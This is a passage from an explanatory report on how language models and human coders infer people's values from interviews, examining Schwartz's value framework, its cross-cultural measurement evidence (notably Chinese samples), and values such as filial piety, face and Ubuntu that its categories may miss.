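# Whose cultural value frameworks language models apply when they infer people's motivations

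## Inferring values from what people say

In psychology, a value is a broad goal that a person treats as important across many situations, such as safety or independence. Value attribution is the judgement that a person holds a value, based on what they said or did. Ethnographers and market researchers make these judgements when they read interviews, and language models now do similar work on a scale few human teams could match. An AI interviewer built by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, questioned 80,508 people in 159 countries in one week, according to The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want*. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people* describes how Claude classifiers then put each person's main wish for AI into a single category. Research on values in the strict sense mostly takes its categories from academic psychology, especially the ten basic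 values of Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem.

### One answer, five labels

In an invented interview, a father in a Chinese city describes the largest purchase of his life, a flat near a good school. He put buying it ahead of repairs his back teeth had needed for two years. He adds that his own parents did the same for him.

The most obvious label is benevolence, which is concern for the welfare of the people one sees every day. On this reading, the father wanted a good life for his child and would have bought the flat even if nobody else had ever heard about it. Conformity could also explain the purchase: his in-laws and neighbours expect it of a father, and he would put up with a bad tooth to avoid their disapproval. According to Schwartz in *Basic Human Values*, both values promote cooperation, but benevolence provides an inner motive for it, while conformity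 relies on the wish to avoid bad outcomes for oneself.

The remark about his parents could support Conformity or Tradition, depending on what he defers to. Conformity means deference to people he deals with regularly, whose expectations may change, while Tradition means deference to fixed customs from the past. If the neighbours all began to rent, a conforming father might rent too, but a traditional one would still buy.

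Security fits if the father sees the flat as a safe place for the family's savings and the school as protection against a bad job market. Schwartz defines achievement as *personal* success by social standards, so it fits only if he counts the child's place at a good school as his own success.

The choice of label matters because each leads to a different guess about how he would react. If the city stopped admitting pupils by address, a father who cared most about Security would worry about the flat's resale price. One who cared most about Achievement would look for another way to compete, perhaps by hiring a tutor with a famous record. One who cared most about Benevolence might just be relieved.

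The father may also hold several of these values at once. Schwartz (2022) writes that any behaviour typically has implications for more than one value. He adds that values rarely affect everyday decisions consciously, so even the father might be unable to settle the question if asked. People do become aware of their values when a decision involves a conflict between values they cherish, and the choice between a flat and a set of teeth arguably involves such a conflict.

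### What counts as a value

Schwartz (1994), in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in a person's life. By this definition, security and independence are values, but thirst and a preference for blue ties are not.

In *Social Values and Norms*, Marini distinguishes values more finely from attitudes, norms and needs, and the father's story has examples of each. An attitude is a set of beliefs about one object, such as his good opinion of this particular school. A norm is a rule about acceptable conduct in a given setting. In his case, the norm might be that fathers in his district house their children near a good school. Marini notes that norms produce a feeling of obligation, while values produce attraction or repulsion. A need is something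 a person must have to keep functioning, such as working teeth.

A motive is whatever moved him to this one act. It can be a value, but it can also be an emotion, a drive or a need, so an accurate account of the purchase might not include any values. For example, he may have made it because the landlord was about to evict the family, or because he is afraid of dentists.

Attributing a value to him goes much further, because it implies that the same goal would also matter to him at work, in politics, or in the advice he gives his sister. One purchase is weak evidence for that, and it is weaker for some values than for others. *Values and Behavior* (Bardi and Schwartz, 2003) compared people's values with the common, recurrent behaviours that express them. Stimulation and Tradition were strongly related to the matching behaviour. Hedonism, Power, Universalism and Self-direction were moderately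 related, and Security, Conformity, Achievement and Benevolence only marginally. Four of the father's five possible labels are in that weakest group. One plausible reason for the weak relation is that social pressure leads people to do caring or rule-abiding things whether or not they hold the value. The reasons he gives for buying the flat therefore deserve more weight than the purchase itself.

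### Schwartz's ten values

A value framework is a fixed set of value categories, with definitions and claims about how the categories relate. Psychology has several, and *Psychology and Value* covers those of Vernon and Allport, Rokeach, Schwartz and Gouveia. Milton Rokeach's 1973 survey contained 36 values. He gathered values from the literature, interviews with people in Michigan and words for personality traits, then cut the list down to items that overlapped as little as possible. He had no theory of which *types* of value there are, and Schwartz began from that problem.

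Schwartz derives ten values from three universal requirements of human life: the needs of individuals as biological organisms, the coordination of social interaction, and the smooth functioning and survival of groups. People have to talk about these requirements to deal with them together, and they do so in terms of values. Conformity, for example, comes from the requirements of interaction and group survival, since both suffer unless people restrain impulses that hurt others. Self-direction comes from the organism's need for mastery and from the autonomy that interaction requires.

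| Value | Central goal | Requirements behind it | Higher-order group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Organism, interaction | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Organism | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Organism | Between openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Personal success by social standards | Interaction, group | Self-enhancement |
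| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Interaction, group | Self-enhancement |
| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | All three | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint of acts that would upset others or break social expectations | Interaction, group | Conservation |
| Tradition | Acceptance of the customs and ideas of one's culture or religion | Group | Conservation |
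| Benevolence | Welfare of the people one is often in contact with | All three | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection of all people and of nature | Organism, group | Self-transcendence |

### The circle

The order of the rows matters because Schwartz arranges the values in a circle, with Universalism next to Self-direction. Tradition and Conformity share one wedge, with Tradition on the outside. The arrangement is based on the assumption that actions in pursuit of one value help or hinder the pursuit of others. Seeking success for oneself tends to get in the way of helping people who need one's help, so Achievement and Benevolence are on opposing sides. Tradition is opposed to Stimulation because accepting inherited customs inhibits the search for novelty. Benevolence and Conformity are close together because both involve behaviour that one's close group approves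 of.

Two opposed pairs of higher-order groups sum this up. Openness to change faces conservation, and self-enhancement faces self-transcendence.

The circle also makes the theory testable. If an attitude correlates most positively with one value, its correlations with the others should fall steadily in both directions around the circle to the most negative one. Schwartz gives the example of voting for a left-wing party. If this correlates most positively with Universalism and most negatively with Security, its correlations with Benevolence, Tradition and Conformity should lie in between, declining in that order.

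Four of the father's labels, Benevolence, Conformity, Tradition and Security, are next to each other on Schwartz's circle of values. By the theory's measure, two coders who disagree over Tradition and Conformity are therefore close to agreement. Achievement is most of the way across the circle, and a coder who chooses it disagrees with the Benevolence coder about whom the father acted for. Schwartz holds that people can pursue competing values, but only through different acts and at different times. That leaves little room for a father who sees his child's success and his own as the same thing.

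The borders between neighbouring values are deliberately imprecise. Schwartz calls them "conceptually convenient decisions" about where one fuzzy set ends and the next begins, and he and his co-authors have compared the values to the continuum of colours. Coders therefore sometimes disagree because a statement falls between two values, much as a shade can fall between blue and green.

### From ten values to nineteen

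If the borders are a matter of convenience, a researcher can draw more of them. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012), in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, divided the same circle into nineteen values and tested the division on 6,059 people in ten countries, none of them in East Asia, sub-Saharan Africa or Latin America. Six of the ten values split:

- Self-direction into thought and action
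- Power into dominance over people and control of resources
- Security into personal and societal
- Conformity into obeying rules and avoiding upset to other people
- Benevolence into caring and dependability
- Universalism into concern for all people, protection of nature, and tolerance

Stimulation, Hedonism, Achievement and Tradition each remained a single value. Humility and Face are new as separate categories. Earlier questionnaires had mixed Humility in with Tradition. Face is the wish to maintain one's public image and avoid humiliation.

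Several of these changes affect which labels fit the father. Face is a sixth label for him if he dreaded being the only parent on the staircase whose child went to the bad school. Under the ten-value scheme, a coder would probably have filed that under Power, which seems wrong for him. Tradition fits him better under the 2012 definition, which mentions family traditions, than under the older one, which mentioned only culture and religion. Security and Benevolence still overlap, even in the questionnaires. Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the item "family security" mainly measures personal security but also expresses caring.

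Health has no settled place in Schwartz's framework of values. In 45% of 255 samples, the health item fell in regions far from the other Security items. Schwartz and colleagues suggest that health may be an additional value whose meaning varies considerably between cultures.

Psychologists normally measure the nineteen values with a questionnaire of 57 short portraits, three for each value, and people rate how much each portrait resembles them. Some people give high ratings to everything, so researchers correct for that, as *AI and My Values* (2026) sets out:

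centred score = mean of the value's three items − mean of all 57 items

If the father's three ratings for caring averaged 5.5 and all his ratings averaged 4.5, his score for caring would be +1. This score measures priority, or how much weight he gives caring relative to his other values. His interview answer doesn't provide this information, because he never compared caring with tolerance or adventure. A label that an interviewer takes from his words shows at most that a value was present, and it takes a further inference to conclude that this value outranks the others in his life.

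### Coding, by hand and by model

In *coding*, researchers label passages of an interview with categories according to written definitions. In inductive coding, they develop the labels from the material and revise the list as they read, while in deductive coding they start with an existing list. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) tried both with language models. It first showed a model survey answers one after another and let it maintain its own list of labels. It later settled on ValueCompass, an existing list based on Schwartz's theory, citing the theory's successful use across cultures and frequent use in work on language models. Frameworks commonly spread this way, with researchers choosing them because others have used them before.

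To make a model code deductively, a researcher gives it the text, the definitions and an instruction about the form of the answer. For example, a prompt in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) casts the model as an expert in Schwartz's theory, gives the name and definition of one value, and asks how well a text aligns with that value on a five-step scale from "Strongly Opposes" to "Strongly Aligns". It also tells the model to consider intent and underlying meaning, so that the model can identify values the speaker doesn't name. Longer texts need more processing. In *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?*, Kostina, Dikaiakos and colleagues (2026) gave models two-hour interviews from China, whole or in segments, asked them to rank the ten values, and compared the top three with those of human experts.

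The format of the model's output partly determines which values it finds. A model that rates the father's answer on one value at a time can find all five labels present. If it ranks the labels and keeps only the top three, two are lost, and if it picks a single main category, four are lost.

The model's training also affects the result. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of web pages, books and other documents, which for most well-known models are largely in English. In *post-training*, its developers adjust it using example answers and ratings from people or other models. The prompt defines Benevolence, but both stages affect how readily the model connects that definition with a story about a flat and a tooth.

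### Two ways to be wrong

Suppose a model labels the father's answer Security, and people in his city find the label absurd. The fault may lie in the framework, whose categories may divide his reasons wrongly or omit them. The societies psychologists have studied most are Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD), and a framework from their field may reflect the habits of those societies, although Schwartz and his collaborators have tested his in dozens of countries. The fault may instead lie in the reader, whether a human coder or a model, who may choose another category even when a suitable one is available. This could happen through projection (reading one's own values into the speaker) or stereotyping (reading in the values one believes typical of Chinese fathers).

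So every attribution raises two questions. Does the framework fit the speaker? And does the reader apply it without bias?

A better list of values helps mainly with the first fault, and a more capable model helps only with the second. To tell which fault is present, a researcher could give the same definitions to several coders who know the father's city well. If they agree on Benevolence and the model still assigns Security, the fault is more likely in the model. If they complain that none of the ten labels fits, the fault is probably in the list. If they split evenly among the five, his short answer may simply not have told them enough.

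## Does Schwartz's circle of values hold outside the West?

Schwartz proposed his values as universal, which can mean three things. It may mean that people everywhere distinguish the same values. It may mean that the values have the same order around the circle, with Security close to Conformity and far from Stimulation in both Ghana and France. Or it may mean that researchers can compare scores between countries, so that a higher average for Tradition in Ghana shows that Ghanaians care more about tradition than the French do. There is strong evidence that people distinguish most of the values, decent evidence that the order is the same, with some clear exceptions, and poor evidence that scores can be compared.

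Schwartz's circle predicts only which values tend to go together, so two people can rank the ten values in opposite orders and both fit it. A survey in which Chinese respondents put Security first is therefore not evidence against the theory, but finding that the people who prize Security most also prize Stimulation most would be evidence against it.

### What two countries must have in common

A questionnaire has measurement invariance, a statistical property, when it measures the same thing in the same way in different groups. Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues (2014), in *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test*, distinguish three levels: configural, metric and scalar.

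An invented example shows how they differ. One questionnaire item reads "Obeying all the laws is important to her", and it belongs to a set of three that measure rule-following. Suppose that in country A people's ratings of it behave like this:

rating = 4.0 + 0.8 × strength of the value

The researcher wants to know the strength, where 0 means a middling regard for rules and 1 means a clearly higher one. Psychologists call the 0.8 a loading and the 4.0 an intercept.

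People in country B might read the item as a question about staying out of trouble with the police. Their answers would then correlate with their answers to the personal security items, configural invariance would fail, and the two countries' scores would measure different things.

The problem is subtler if the item does measure rule-following in B but has a loading of only 0.2. The same difference in regard for rules then moves the rating by 0.8 in A and by 0.2 in B. Metric invariance fails, and a researcher who compares how strongly rule-following is associated with voting in the two countries will get a misleading answer.

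Finally, the loading may match while the intercept in B is 4.6, perhaps because the translator chose a milder verb than "obey" or because people there think it rude to disagree with such a statement. This is a failure of scalar invariance. Country B's average comes out 0.6 higher even though people there don't care more about rules.

| Level | What must match between countries | What researchers may then compare |
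|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which value | Whether people distinguish the same values |
| Metric | The loadings as well | How values relate to one another, to attitudes and to behaviour |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Average scores |

Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021), in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, hold that metric invariance also allows researchers to compare the order in which countries rank the values. That seems too generous, because the ranking is based on average scores, which a shifted intercept can change. Going by the median scores in their data, adding 0.6 to all three rule-following items would move that value from sixteenth place to seventh.

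### From 20 countries to 49 groups

Schwartz's first large test, in 1992, covered 20 countries. Respondents rated several dozen abstract values, such as being broad-minded or preserving one's public image, as guiding principles in their lives. Strack and Dobewall (2012), in *The Value Structure in Socioeconomically Less Developed European Countries*, write that Schwartz and Sagiv reported in 1995 that the number of values that fell outside their expected place in the circle depended on the region. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Values and Behavior Among Minorities in Southwest China*, write that Schwartz had left four of the five Chinese samples out of the 1992 analysis because they matched the expected order poorly. Excluding those samples made the overall fit look better.

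Some of the poor fit comes from the questionnaire. Schwartz and Cieciuch acknowledge that its abstract terms worked less well with adolescents and less educated people. But they also cite a later analysis by Fischer, which compared each of 53 teacher samples' arrangement of the values with the overall one. The average similarity was 0.525, on an index where 1 means identical and anything below 0.85 counts as a mismatch. Because these samples were teachers, a lack of schooling is unlikely to explain the result.

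The questionnaire made of short portraits does far better. Between 2017 and 2020, researchers gave its latest version to 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups, using 32 language versions, and Schwartz and Cieciuch analysed the answers. Most groups were convenience samples, meaning people the researchers could easily reach. Twenty-six of the 49 groups come from the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand or Europe excluding Russia. Sub-Saharan Africa contributes only Ghana and South Africa, and both groups answered in English. The 400 Ghanaians had a mean age of 22.9 with a standard deviation of 1.5, which suggests they were university students.

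For fifteen of the nineteen values, people in at least 41 groups answered the value's three items consistently enough for the measure to count as reliable. Achievement was reliable in 27 groups, personal security in 16 and humility in four.

People also told most of the values apart. The statistical model that separates the self-transcendence values fitted in nearly every group, and the models for openness to change and conservation fitted in more than four-fifths. Self-enhancement was the exception. The model separating achievement, dominance over people and control of resources met the strictest criterion in only 22 groups, and fitted worst in the Philippines, in Ghana and among Israeli Arabs. It fitted better in countries with higher scores on the Human Development Index, a measure of income, health and schooling (r = 0.55). Schwartz and Cieciuch suggest that where resources are scarce,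 people have less reason to make fine distinctions between kinds of self-interest. They could make the model fit everywhere by adjusting it for each group, but a model that needs different adjustments in different countries is weaker evidence that the values have a common meaning.

Configural and metric invariance held across all 49 groups for the other three sets of values. Scalar invariance failed by a wide margin for every set. Researchers test it by forcing the intercepts to be equal and measuring how much worse the model then fits. For the conservation values, an index of fit with a maximum of 1 fell from 0.940 to 0.933 when Schwartz and Cieciuch equalised the loadings, and then to 0.865 when they equalised the intercepts. The largest drop usually accepted at each step is 0.01.

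In the pooled data, the values fell around the circle in exactly the predicted order. When each group was analysed separately, one of the circle's two dimensions matched the prediction well in every group, and the other did so in 40 groups. The groups with a weaker match on the second dimension include Costa Rica, Ecuador, Ghana, Indonesia, Israeli Arabs, the Philippines, South Korea and Turkey, and the mismatch was clear in Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines. Psychologists would not usually call any of these groups WEIRD. But China, Hong Kong, India, Japan, Oman, Peru, South Africa and Vietnam matched well on both dimensions, so the results do not divide simply between the West and the rest.

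### How much less is "somewhat less well"?

Schwartz's circle of values has two dimensions. One runs from values with a personal focus, such as Hedonism and Achievement, to values with a social focus, such as Benevolence and Tradition. The other runs from growth values, such as Universalism and Self-direction, to protection values, such as Security and Power. This second dimension is weaker and has troubled researchers for years. If people do not experience growth and protection as opposed, the circle flattens towards a line, with Universalism, Benevolence, Conformity, Tradition and Security at one end and the remaining five values at the other.

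Bilsky, Janik and Schwartz (2011), in *The structural organization of human values*, tested the circle on 71 representative national samples from 32 countries. The data came from the European Social Survey, which questions people every two years and uses a 21-item version of the portrait questionnaire. They concluded that the circle "fits somewhat less well in less developed societies". Strack and Dobewall thought "somewhat" far too mild. In those same data, they point out, the number of misplaced values in a country correlated at −0.65 with its level of development. The conflict between growth and protection was even more closely tied to development, at −0.85. (The sign is negative because a stronger conflict means a more negative correlation between the two kinds of value.)

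They also objected to how earlier researchers had measured the conflict between growth and protection. Centring the scores on each person's average tends to produce negative correlations by itself, so the two can look opposed even where people hardly feel a conflict.

Strack and Dobewall instead estimated how much of the variation in people's raw answers each dimension explained, using 98 samples from 33 countries between 2002 and 2008. The contrast between growth and protection explained 22% in Austria in 2002 and 2% in Turkey in 2008. It explained less than 5% in nine samples from Hungary, Romania, Slovakia, Turkey and Ukraine, and 5% is about what any one of the 21 items contributes by itself. The contrast between personal and social focus explained at least 10% in every sample. Across countries, the share explained by growth versus protection correlated at about 0.76 with development.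 Strack and Dobewall concluded that, of the two conflicts, only the one between personal and social focus is universal.

This objection is serious, though perhaps not decisive. The weight of each item on each dimension was fixed from the pooled European data, so a country whose people oppose values along different dimensions would score low even if its value structure were no simpler. Romania, Slovakia and Ukraine are also among the 49 groups in Schwartz and Cieciuch, where all three match the circle on both dimensions. But each of those samples had fewer than 250 people, with a mean age around 24, who answered a longer questionnaire. The difference in results could come from better items or from leaving out older and less educated people, and the two datasets are not enough to tell which.

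The dispute affects what a coder can infer about the father who bought the flat. Benevolence and Security are some way apart on the full circle, so coders who choose different labels for his motive also make different predictions about his other values. On a flattened circle, the two values go together. The labels would still describe different reasons for buying the flat, but a coder could infer little about his other values by choosing between them.

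### Comparing scores inside Europe

Scalar invariance fails even among European countries, which are less varied than the 49 groups. Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz (2008), in *Bringing Values Back In*, examined the 21-item questionnaire in 20 countries and could distinguish only seven values, after merging some adjacent ones. Cieciuch and Davidov (2012), in *A comparison of the invariance properties of the PVQ-40 and the PVQ-21*, report that across the first three rounds of the European survey, metric invariance consistently held in most countries for those seven values, while scalar invariance held only within a few subsets of countries.

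A longer questionnaire makes it easier to compare average scores between groups. Some methodologists accept such a comparison if at least two items per value have equal loadings and intercepts across the groups, a condition they call partial scalar invariance. The 21-item version has only two items for most values, so if either item fails this condition, the averages for that value can't be compared. Cieciuch and Davidov gave 40 items to 602 young Germans and 602 young Poles, mostly students, and could compare averages for nine of the ten values. With a 21-item selection from the same answers, they could compare averages for seven.

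Comparisons across countries also hold up better under a more lenient test. With an early version of the 57-item questionnaire, researchers had found scalar invariance for ten of the nineteen values across eight countries (six in Europe, plus Israel and New Zealand). Cieciuch and colleagues reanalysed the data with a method that allows small differences in loadings and intercepts, provided that they average out to zero, and all nineteen values passed. This supports the comparisons only if the differences allowed are small enough to be harmless, and Cieciuch and colleagues call for more simulations to determine how small that is.

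Researchers have also compared average values between populations much farther apart. Munene, Schwartz and Smith (2000), in *Development in sub-Saharan Africa*, described a shared black African culture that emphasises hierarchy and mastery, contrasted it with Western Europe, and drew conclusions for aid agencies and multinational firms. Heim and Maercker (2019) report that Chinese students rated both traditional and modern values as more important than German and Russian students did. They attribute this to rapid social change, in which people adopt new values before giving up old ones. They may be right, but a habit of giving everything higher ratings would produce the same result.

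A country's average value profile can mislead even when it is comparable with other countries' averages. Witte, Stanciu and Boehnke (2020), in *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences*, argue that averaging makes sense only if people in a country have broadly similar profiles. If half of a country prioritized Stimulation and half Security, the average would describe neither group. Witte and colleagues propose counting how many people fit each type of profile instead.

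### China

The Chinese results depend heavily on who answers and which questionnaire they get. In *Testing the Circular Structure of Human Values*, Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle (2012) combined 318 tables of correlations among the ten values and sorted them into eight clusters. The clusters with Nordic, German, Latin European and American samples fitted the circle very well. One Chinese study fell into a cluster they called ambiguous, where the values formed two blocks instead of a circle, with openness and self-enhancement in one and conservation and self-transcendence in the other. They thought this might reflect a contrast between modern and traditional outlooks.

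Heim, Steinmetz and colleagues (2018), in *The circular structure of values*, reexamined the six Chinese samples in that meta-analysis. Plotted on a map, the values lay roughly where the theory predicts, but five of the six samples fitted the circular model rather badly. They then tested the model on 10,652 Chinese college students and found a good fit. They think the earlier samples were too small, since chance distorts correlations more in small samples.

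That is plausible, but the evidence is mixed. Some earlier studies found that larger samples match the circle better, but Schwartz and Cieciuch found no effect of sample size across their 49 groups. The new sample also differed in ways other than size. The students came from just four institutions, as *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) points out, and they answered the 21-item questionnaire.

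Wang and colleagues ran a larger test of the nineteen-value version. Between June 2023 and May 2024, they collected 9,590 usable questionnaires from people aged 11 to 60. Adults answered online, and secondary school pupils filled in paper forms in class. The mean age was 20.7, and nearly six in ten of those in the age table were under 18. Only 91 were over 50.

The four higher-order groups were arranged as Schwartz's theory predicts, with self-transcendence opposite self-enhancement and openness opposite conservation. Three of the nineteen values were not where the theory places them. Benevolence–dependability, being a reliable member of one's group, lay between self-enhancement and conservation, on the far side of the map from benevolence–caring. Personal and societal security were both closer to universalism than predicted. Wang and colleagues attribute the first shift to the Confucian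 regard for trustworthiness as both a duty and a condition of success, and the other two to a culture in which a person's safety depends on the group's.

They devised these explanations after seeing the map, and dependability's position on it is uncertain because the three items measuring it agreed only weakly with one another (a reliability of 0.55). However, Wang and colleagues cite an earlier Chinese survey by Jin and colleagues that supports the result, in which dependability correlated strongly with achievement. If the pattern is real, it matters for the father in the flat, because Schwartz's circle puts a dependable parent opposite an ambitious one, a contrast that many Chinese respondents apparently do not make.

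Wang and colleagues measured consistency between subgroups by comparing each age group with the whole Chinese sample, which is mostly teenagers, rather than with Schwartz's theoretical circle. The 91 people aged 51 to 60 matched the whole sample poorly on both dimensions, but the group is too small to tell a generational difference from noise. Scalar invariance held between men and women but failed between age groups, so researchers cannot safely compare the average scores of Chinese teenagers and Chinese fifty-year-olds, let alone those of China and Germany.

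Societal security, the safety and stability of the wider society, ranked first overall and in every age group except people in their thirties, who put personal security ahead of it. Caring for people close to oneself came second and protecting nature third, with the two kinds of power last. Wang and colleagues contrast this with other cultures, where benevolence usually comes first, and mention patriotism and the pandemic as reasons. Without scalar invariance between countries, that contrast is shaky. The ranking is not very stable within China either:

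| Value | Jin and colleagues (data from before 2020) | Wang and colleagues (2023–24) | Yang and colleagues (southwestern minorities) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security–societal | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Security–personal | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Benevolence–caring | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Benevolence–dependability | 2 | 12 | 4 |
| Conformity–rules | 1 | 14 | 10 |
| Tradition | 17 | 16 | 15 |
| Power–resources | 19 | 18 | 19 |

Rule-following fell from first place to fourteenth between the first two surveys. The pandemic came between them, but the researchers also used different versions of the questionnaire and different samples, so the drop may not mean that Chinese people came to care less about rules. More consistently, safety and caring rank high, while Power and Tradition rank low. Tradition's low rank will matter for judging models that predict Chinese speakers will be traditional.

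### People the surveys have barely reached

This research includes few people from small-scale societies or with little or no schooling. Yang and colleagues came closer than most to including them when they surveyed 532 members of 31 ethnic minorities in southwest China, partly by having postgraduates take questionnaires home to relatives and friends over a national holiday. Twelve of the nineteen values were in the predicted order. Humility was next to self-direction, and the two kinds of benevolence had changed places with universalism and security. But 92% of the respondents had a university-level education, so the survey provides little evidence about villagers who never went to school.

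The representative European samples must include some people with little education, so they hint at how such groups might answer. In Turkey in 2008, the tendency to give high or low ratings overall explained 32% of the variation in answers, compared with 10% for the personal–social contrast and 2% for the growth–protection contrast. Strack and Dobewall consider whether some respondents differentiate less between the portraits because they lack experience with tests. If so, a poor fit in such groups may reflect the questionnaire more than the people's values.

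All of these studies also test Schwartz's list with items written for it, so they cannot reveal a value that is missing from it, no matter whom they sample. Pan and Huang (2023), in *The development of a glossary of contemporary Chinese values*, began with words that Chinese people themselves used for values and arrived at four other dimensions, including self-cultivation.

### From ratings to talk

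Even if the circle held perfectly everywhere, a coder working from the father's interview would lack the comparison between values that the questionnaire provides. The father does not mention the natural environment, which may mean that he cares little about it or just that nobody asked.

The circle also mainly describes differences between people, in that those who rate one value highly tend to rate its neighbours highly too, whereas attribution is about one person. According to Witte and colleagues, the theory would predict that someone who puts Stimulation first puts Hedonism and Self-direction next, and Security, Conformity and Tradition at the bottom. They assign a person to a type only if that person's ranking correlates at 0.50 or more with the ideal ranking for that type, and they leave the rest unclassified. A coder would need the father's ranking of all ten values to apply even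 this test. *Does the Value Circle Exist Within Persons or Only Across Persons?* reports a direct test of the circle within individual profiles, but its only respondents from outside Britain and the United States were university students in Iran.

Coders mostly have to infer people's values from what they did. Yang and colleagues also asked their respondents how often in the past year they had done things meant to express each value. Thirteen of the nineteen values correlated most strongly with their own behaviours or with those of a neighbouring value, which supports the theory. The results are less encouraging for coders, because caring behaviour correlated more strongly with humility (0.64), rule-following (0.54) and tolerance (0.53) than with the value of caring (0.49). Yang and colleagues did not correct for people who rate everything high, which may inflate all of these figures. Even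 so, a coder who inferred caring from caring acts would often have missed a value that predicted the acts better.

The same value can also take different forms in different places. Yang and colleagues cite research by Hanel and colleagues in which Turkish respondents gave equality as much importance as people elsewhere did, but gave gender equality less. A questionnaire item about equality would miss this difference, which an interview about who should look after the children would probably reveal. A coder from another country might then conclude from the interview that the speaker did not value equality at all. To find out how often coders make such mistakes, researchers would have to give the same people the questionnaire and an interview, then check whether coders who saw only the transcripts could identify the priorities people had reported in the questionnaire.

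## Values the ten categories miss or misdescribe

Researchers looking for values that Schwartz's list lacks have to start from something other than the list. Psychologists call categories taken from inside a culture *emic* and categories brought in from outside *etic*. Lancaster University's *Emic-etic distinction* explains that the linguist Kenneth Pike derived the distinction from "phonemic" and "phonetic". Phoneticians describe the sounds of every language with one set of symbols, while a phonemic description covers only the differences that matter in one language. English speakers need the difference between *r* and *l* to tell "rice" from "lice", but Japanese has no pair of words that depends on it. Like phonetic symbols, Schwartz's ten values are meant to apply everywhere.

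The psychologist Berry, in *Imposed Etics—Emics—Derived Etics*, tried to combine the two approaches. Researchers usually begin with an "imposed etic", a category from their own culture that they apply to another without knowing whether it fits. They then study the other culture in its own terms and keep whatever the two cultures share, which is the "derived etic". An imposed category may therefore be a good one, and the objection to it is that nobody has checked whether it fits.

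*Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* (Sheppard, Bizumic and colleagues, 2026) describes a nine-level scale of how far a test imposes outside ideas on a culture. It runs from the literal translation of a foreign test to a test whose concepts and questions come from inside the culture. Even a literal translation can change the meaning. "Talkative" is a standard sign of extraversion in English but can sound like a criticism in Portuguese, Samoan or German. A language model that applies Schwartz's English definitions to a translated Chinese interview is close to the literal-translation end of the scale.

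Outside categories also have an advantage. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, argue that researchers who look at one group's values in isolation often get a distorted picture of its culture. Someone who read only Chinese interviews might conclude that devotion to family sets Chinese people apart, even though people in most countries rank concern for those close to them at or near the top of their values.

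### Missing or misfiled

Critics of the ten categories often conflate two complaints. One is that a value has no category, so the coder must drop it or force it into one that doesn't fit. The other is that a value's category implies a motive the speaker doesn't have. The second problem is harder to notice because the coder still has a label to write down.

Schwartz's own work shows where he files several disputed values. The middle column follows his 1994 article and the right-hand one the 2012 revision:

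| Questionnaire item | Among the ten values | Among the nineteen |
|---|---|---|
| Honouring parents and elders | Conformity | Conformity (avoiding upset to others) |
| Returning favours | Security | Security (personal) |
| Preserving one's public image | Power | Face |
| Being devout | Tradition | Tradition |
| Accepting one's portion in life | Tradition | Humility |

Evidence supports these placements. Schwartz mapped the correlations among 56 such items in 97 samples from 44 countries, and honouring parents fell in the Conformity region in more than 90% of the samples. People who care a lot about honouring their parents also tend to care about politeness and obedience, but this correlation doesn't show why a particular son honours his mother.

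### Filial piety

Filial piety is the duty of children to respect, obey and care for their parents. *Chinese Cultural Values and Entrepreneurship* (Fan, 1995) lists love and obedience as the Confucian principles of the bond between father and son. The father who bought the flat might add that his widowed mother will live there too, and that he would never consider a care home because she raised him.

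A coder limited to Schwartz's ten values could label the son's motive Conformity, where Schwartz places honouring parents. Tradition would fit if he is following a custom, and Benevolence if he simply wants his mother to be well. None of these labels covers his stated reason, which is that he owes her something. The closest item in Schwartz's questionnaire is about returning favours and mentions avoiding indebtedness. It belongs to personal security, so a coder who took the debt seriously might group him with people concerned about their own safety.

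His motive would affect what he did next. A benevolent son could do less for his mother if she were rich and healthy, with two daughters living next door, and a conforming son could do less if nobody would ever find out. A son repaying a debt would still owe it in both cases, and kindness to someone else's mother wouldn't count towards it.

Not every devoted son is motivated by a sense of debt to his parents, and that motive may not be specifically Chinese. Ho, Xie and colleagues (2012), in *Filial piety and traditional Chinese values*, based their measures of filial piety on materials from Chinese high and popular culture. But Bedford, Yeh and Tan (2022), in *Filial piety as a universal construct*, treat it as a psychological motivation that people outside China can also have. If they are right, the ten categories also misdescribe an Irish daughter who gives up her job to nurse the father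 who brought her up alone. The problem is easier to see among Chinese speakers because they have a common word for this motivation.

### Face

Schwartz placed concern for face under Power, one of his ten values, but it never fitted well there. Preserving one's public image fell in the Power region in fewer than two-thirds of his samples, and in a neighbouring region in most of the others.

A man who has lost his job still leaves home in a suit every morning so that the neighbours won't know. A coder who labelled his motive Power would expect him to enjoy giving orders, but nothing in the story suggests that he does. He is only defending his prestige, a motive the 2012 revision covers by placing Face between Power and Security. Schwartz and colleagues reason that people can use prestige to control others, while defending it protects them from attacks on their public image.

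The revised category still covers only one's own face. The entry for face in Fan's list of Chinese values includes giving it as well as protecting, gaining and losing it. Sheppard and colleagues describe a Chinese personality inventory in which one factor covers saving face for oneself and for others, avoiding open conflict and returning favours.

A manager who ignores a colleague's mistake in a meeting and raises it in private an hour later is giving the colleague face. A coder with nineteen labels to choose from would probably pick interpersonal conformity, the wish not to upset people. That label would suggest that she finds the private conversation hard too, but she may not mind it at all if her concern was to keep others from hearing it.

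### Ubuntu

Ubuntu is a southern African philosophy that takes its name from a Nguni proverb, usually translated as "a person is a person through other persons". *Is Ubuntu distinctly African?* (Steyn and Msweli, 2026) defines it as a way of life that puts empathy, respect, community, generosity and harmony at the centre of personal development and society.

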